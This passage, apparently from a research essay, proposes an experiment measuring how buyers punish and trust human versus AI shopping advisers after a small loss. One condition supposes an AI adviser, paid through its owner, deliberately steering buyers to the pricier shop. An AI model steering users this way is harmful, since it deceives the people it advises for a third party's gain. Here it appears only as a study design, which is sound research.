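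An auditor who reads only transcripts would face the same difficulty. One with access to the vendor's instructions and payment records could do much better, but most users would have to trust the auditor's findings.

### An experiment with six groups

No experiment described so far holds the loss constant while comparing chance, error and paid steering for both human and AI advisers. A simple shopping task could do this. Participants buy a gift card from one of two shops, but only an adviser can see the prices. The adviser is a person in half of the groups and an AI assistant in the other half. The adviser always works for another participant, the owner, who keeps whatever the buyer overpays.

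Everyone in the main comparison overpays by $2, for one of three reasons:

- **Chance:** the adviser picks the cheaper shop, but a random draw then raises its price.
- **Error:** the owner asks for the cheaper shop, but the adviser misreads a cluttered price list.
- **Paid steering:** the adviser finds the cheaper shop but recommends the other one, because the owner has ordered it to in return for the extra money.

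The owner gains $2 in all six groups. If the gain varied, participants might punish steering only because it left someone else richer, as some players in the earlier dice games seem to have done. To avoid deceiving anyone, the researchers could record real cases in advance and match each buyer with one of them, with the owner's payment still at stake.

The explanations should name the owner and describe the motive in the same words for a human and an AI. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) offers a precedent. Some participants were told that the AI or human overseeing a shoe company's manufacturing had previously put financial gain above ethics. But the study measured only whether people intended to buy the shoes, and they gave up nothing by answering.

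Buyers in the proposed experiment should have to pay to punish, as participants did in Leib and colleagues' experiment. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), participants could raise or lower the pay of someone who might have delegated a task to a machine or a person, and they decided in advance for every combination of choice and result. Buyers should instead decide after they learn what happened, because planning for every outcome might change how much they care about intentions. In *Anger and Gender*, 597 Italians played a trust game, learned whether their partner had let them down, and could then punish in a later game. Buyers could spend up to $3 to fine the owner or to lower the adviser's published rating, which would let them penalise software even though it has no earnings to lose.

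They would then make ten more purchases, with or without the adviser. Before each one, they would estimate the chance that its advice was good and earn a bonus for accuracy. After one randomly chosen estimate, the researchers would offer the same gamble on an urn with exactly the odds the buyer had estimated. A buyer who refuses the adviser but accepts the urn is averse to betrayal, while one who refuses both just thinks the odds are poor. The offer should be a surprise so that buyers have no reason to misstate their estimates.

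Additional groups could test the other predictions. Some buyers would read about the commission before they shopped, and others would receive an apology or the results of an independent audit after the loss. Some later purchases could involve an adviser owned by a rival. A follow-up a week later would show whether the people who imposed the largest fines also stayed away.

It takes about 340 people per group, or roughly 2,000 across the six main groups, to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between two groups. Testing whether the extra punishment for steering is smaller with an AI than with a human requires comparing two differences, which takes about 4,000 people for an effect of the same size.

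Buyers might fine the owner just as heavily when an AI steered them, yet accept the AI's advice as readily as a draw from the urn. They would then be blaming the vendor for the betrayal and treating the assistant as a device. In that case, the 0.32 threshold would better predict whether they keep using the assistant, and the size of the fines would be little help in estimating how many leave.
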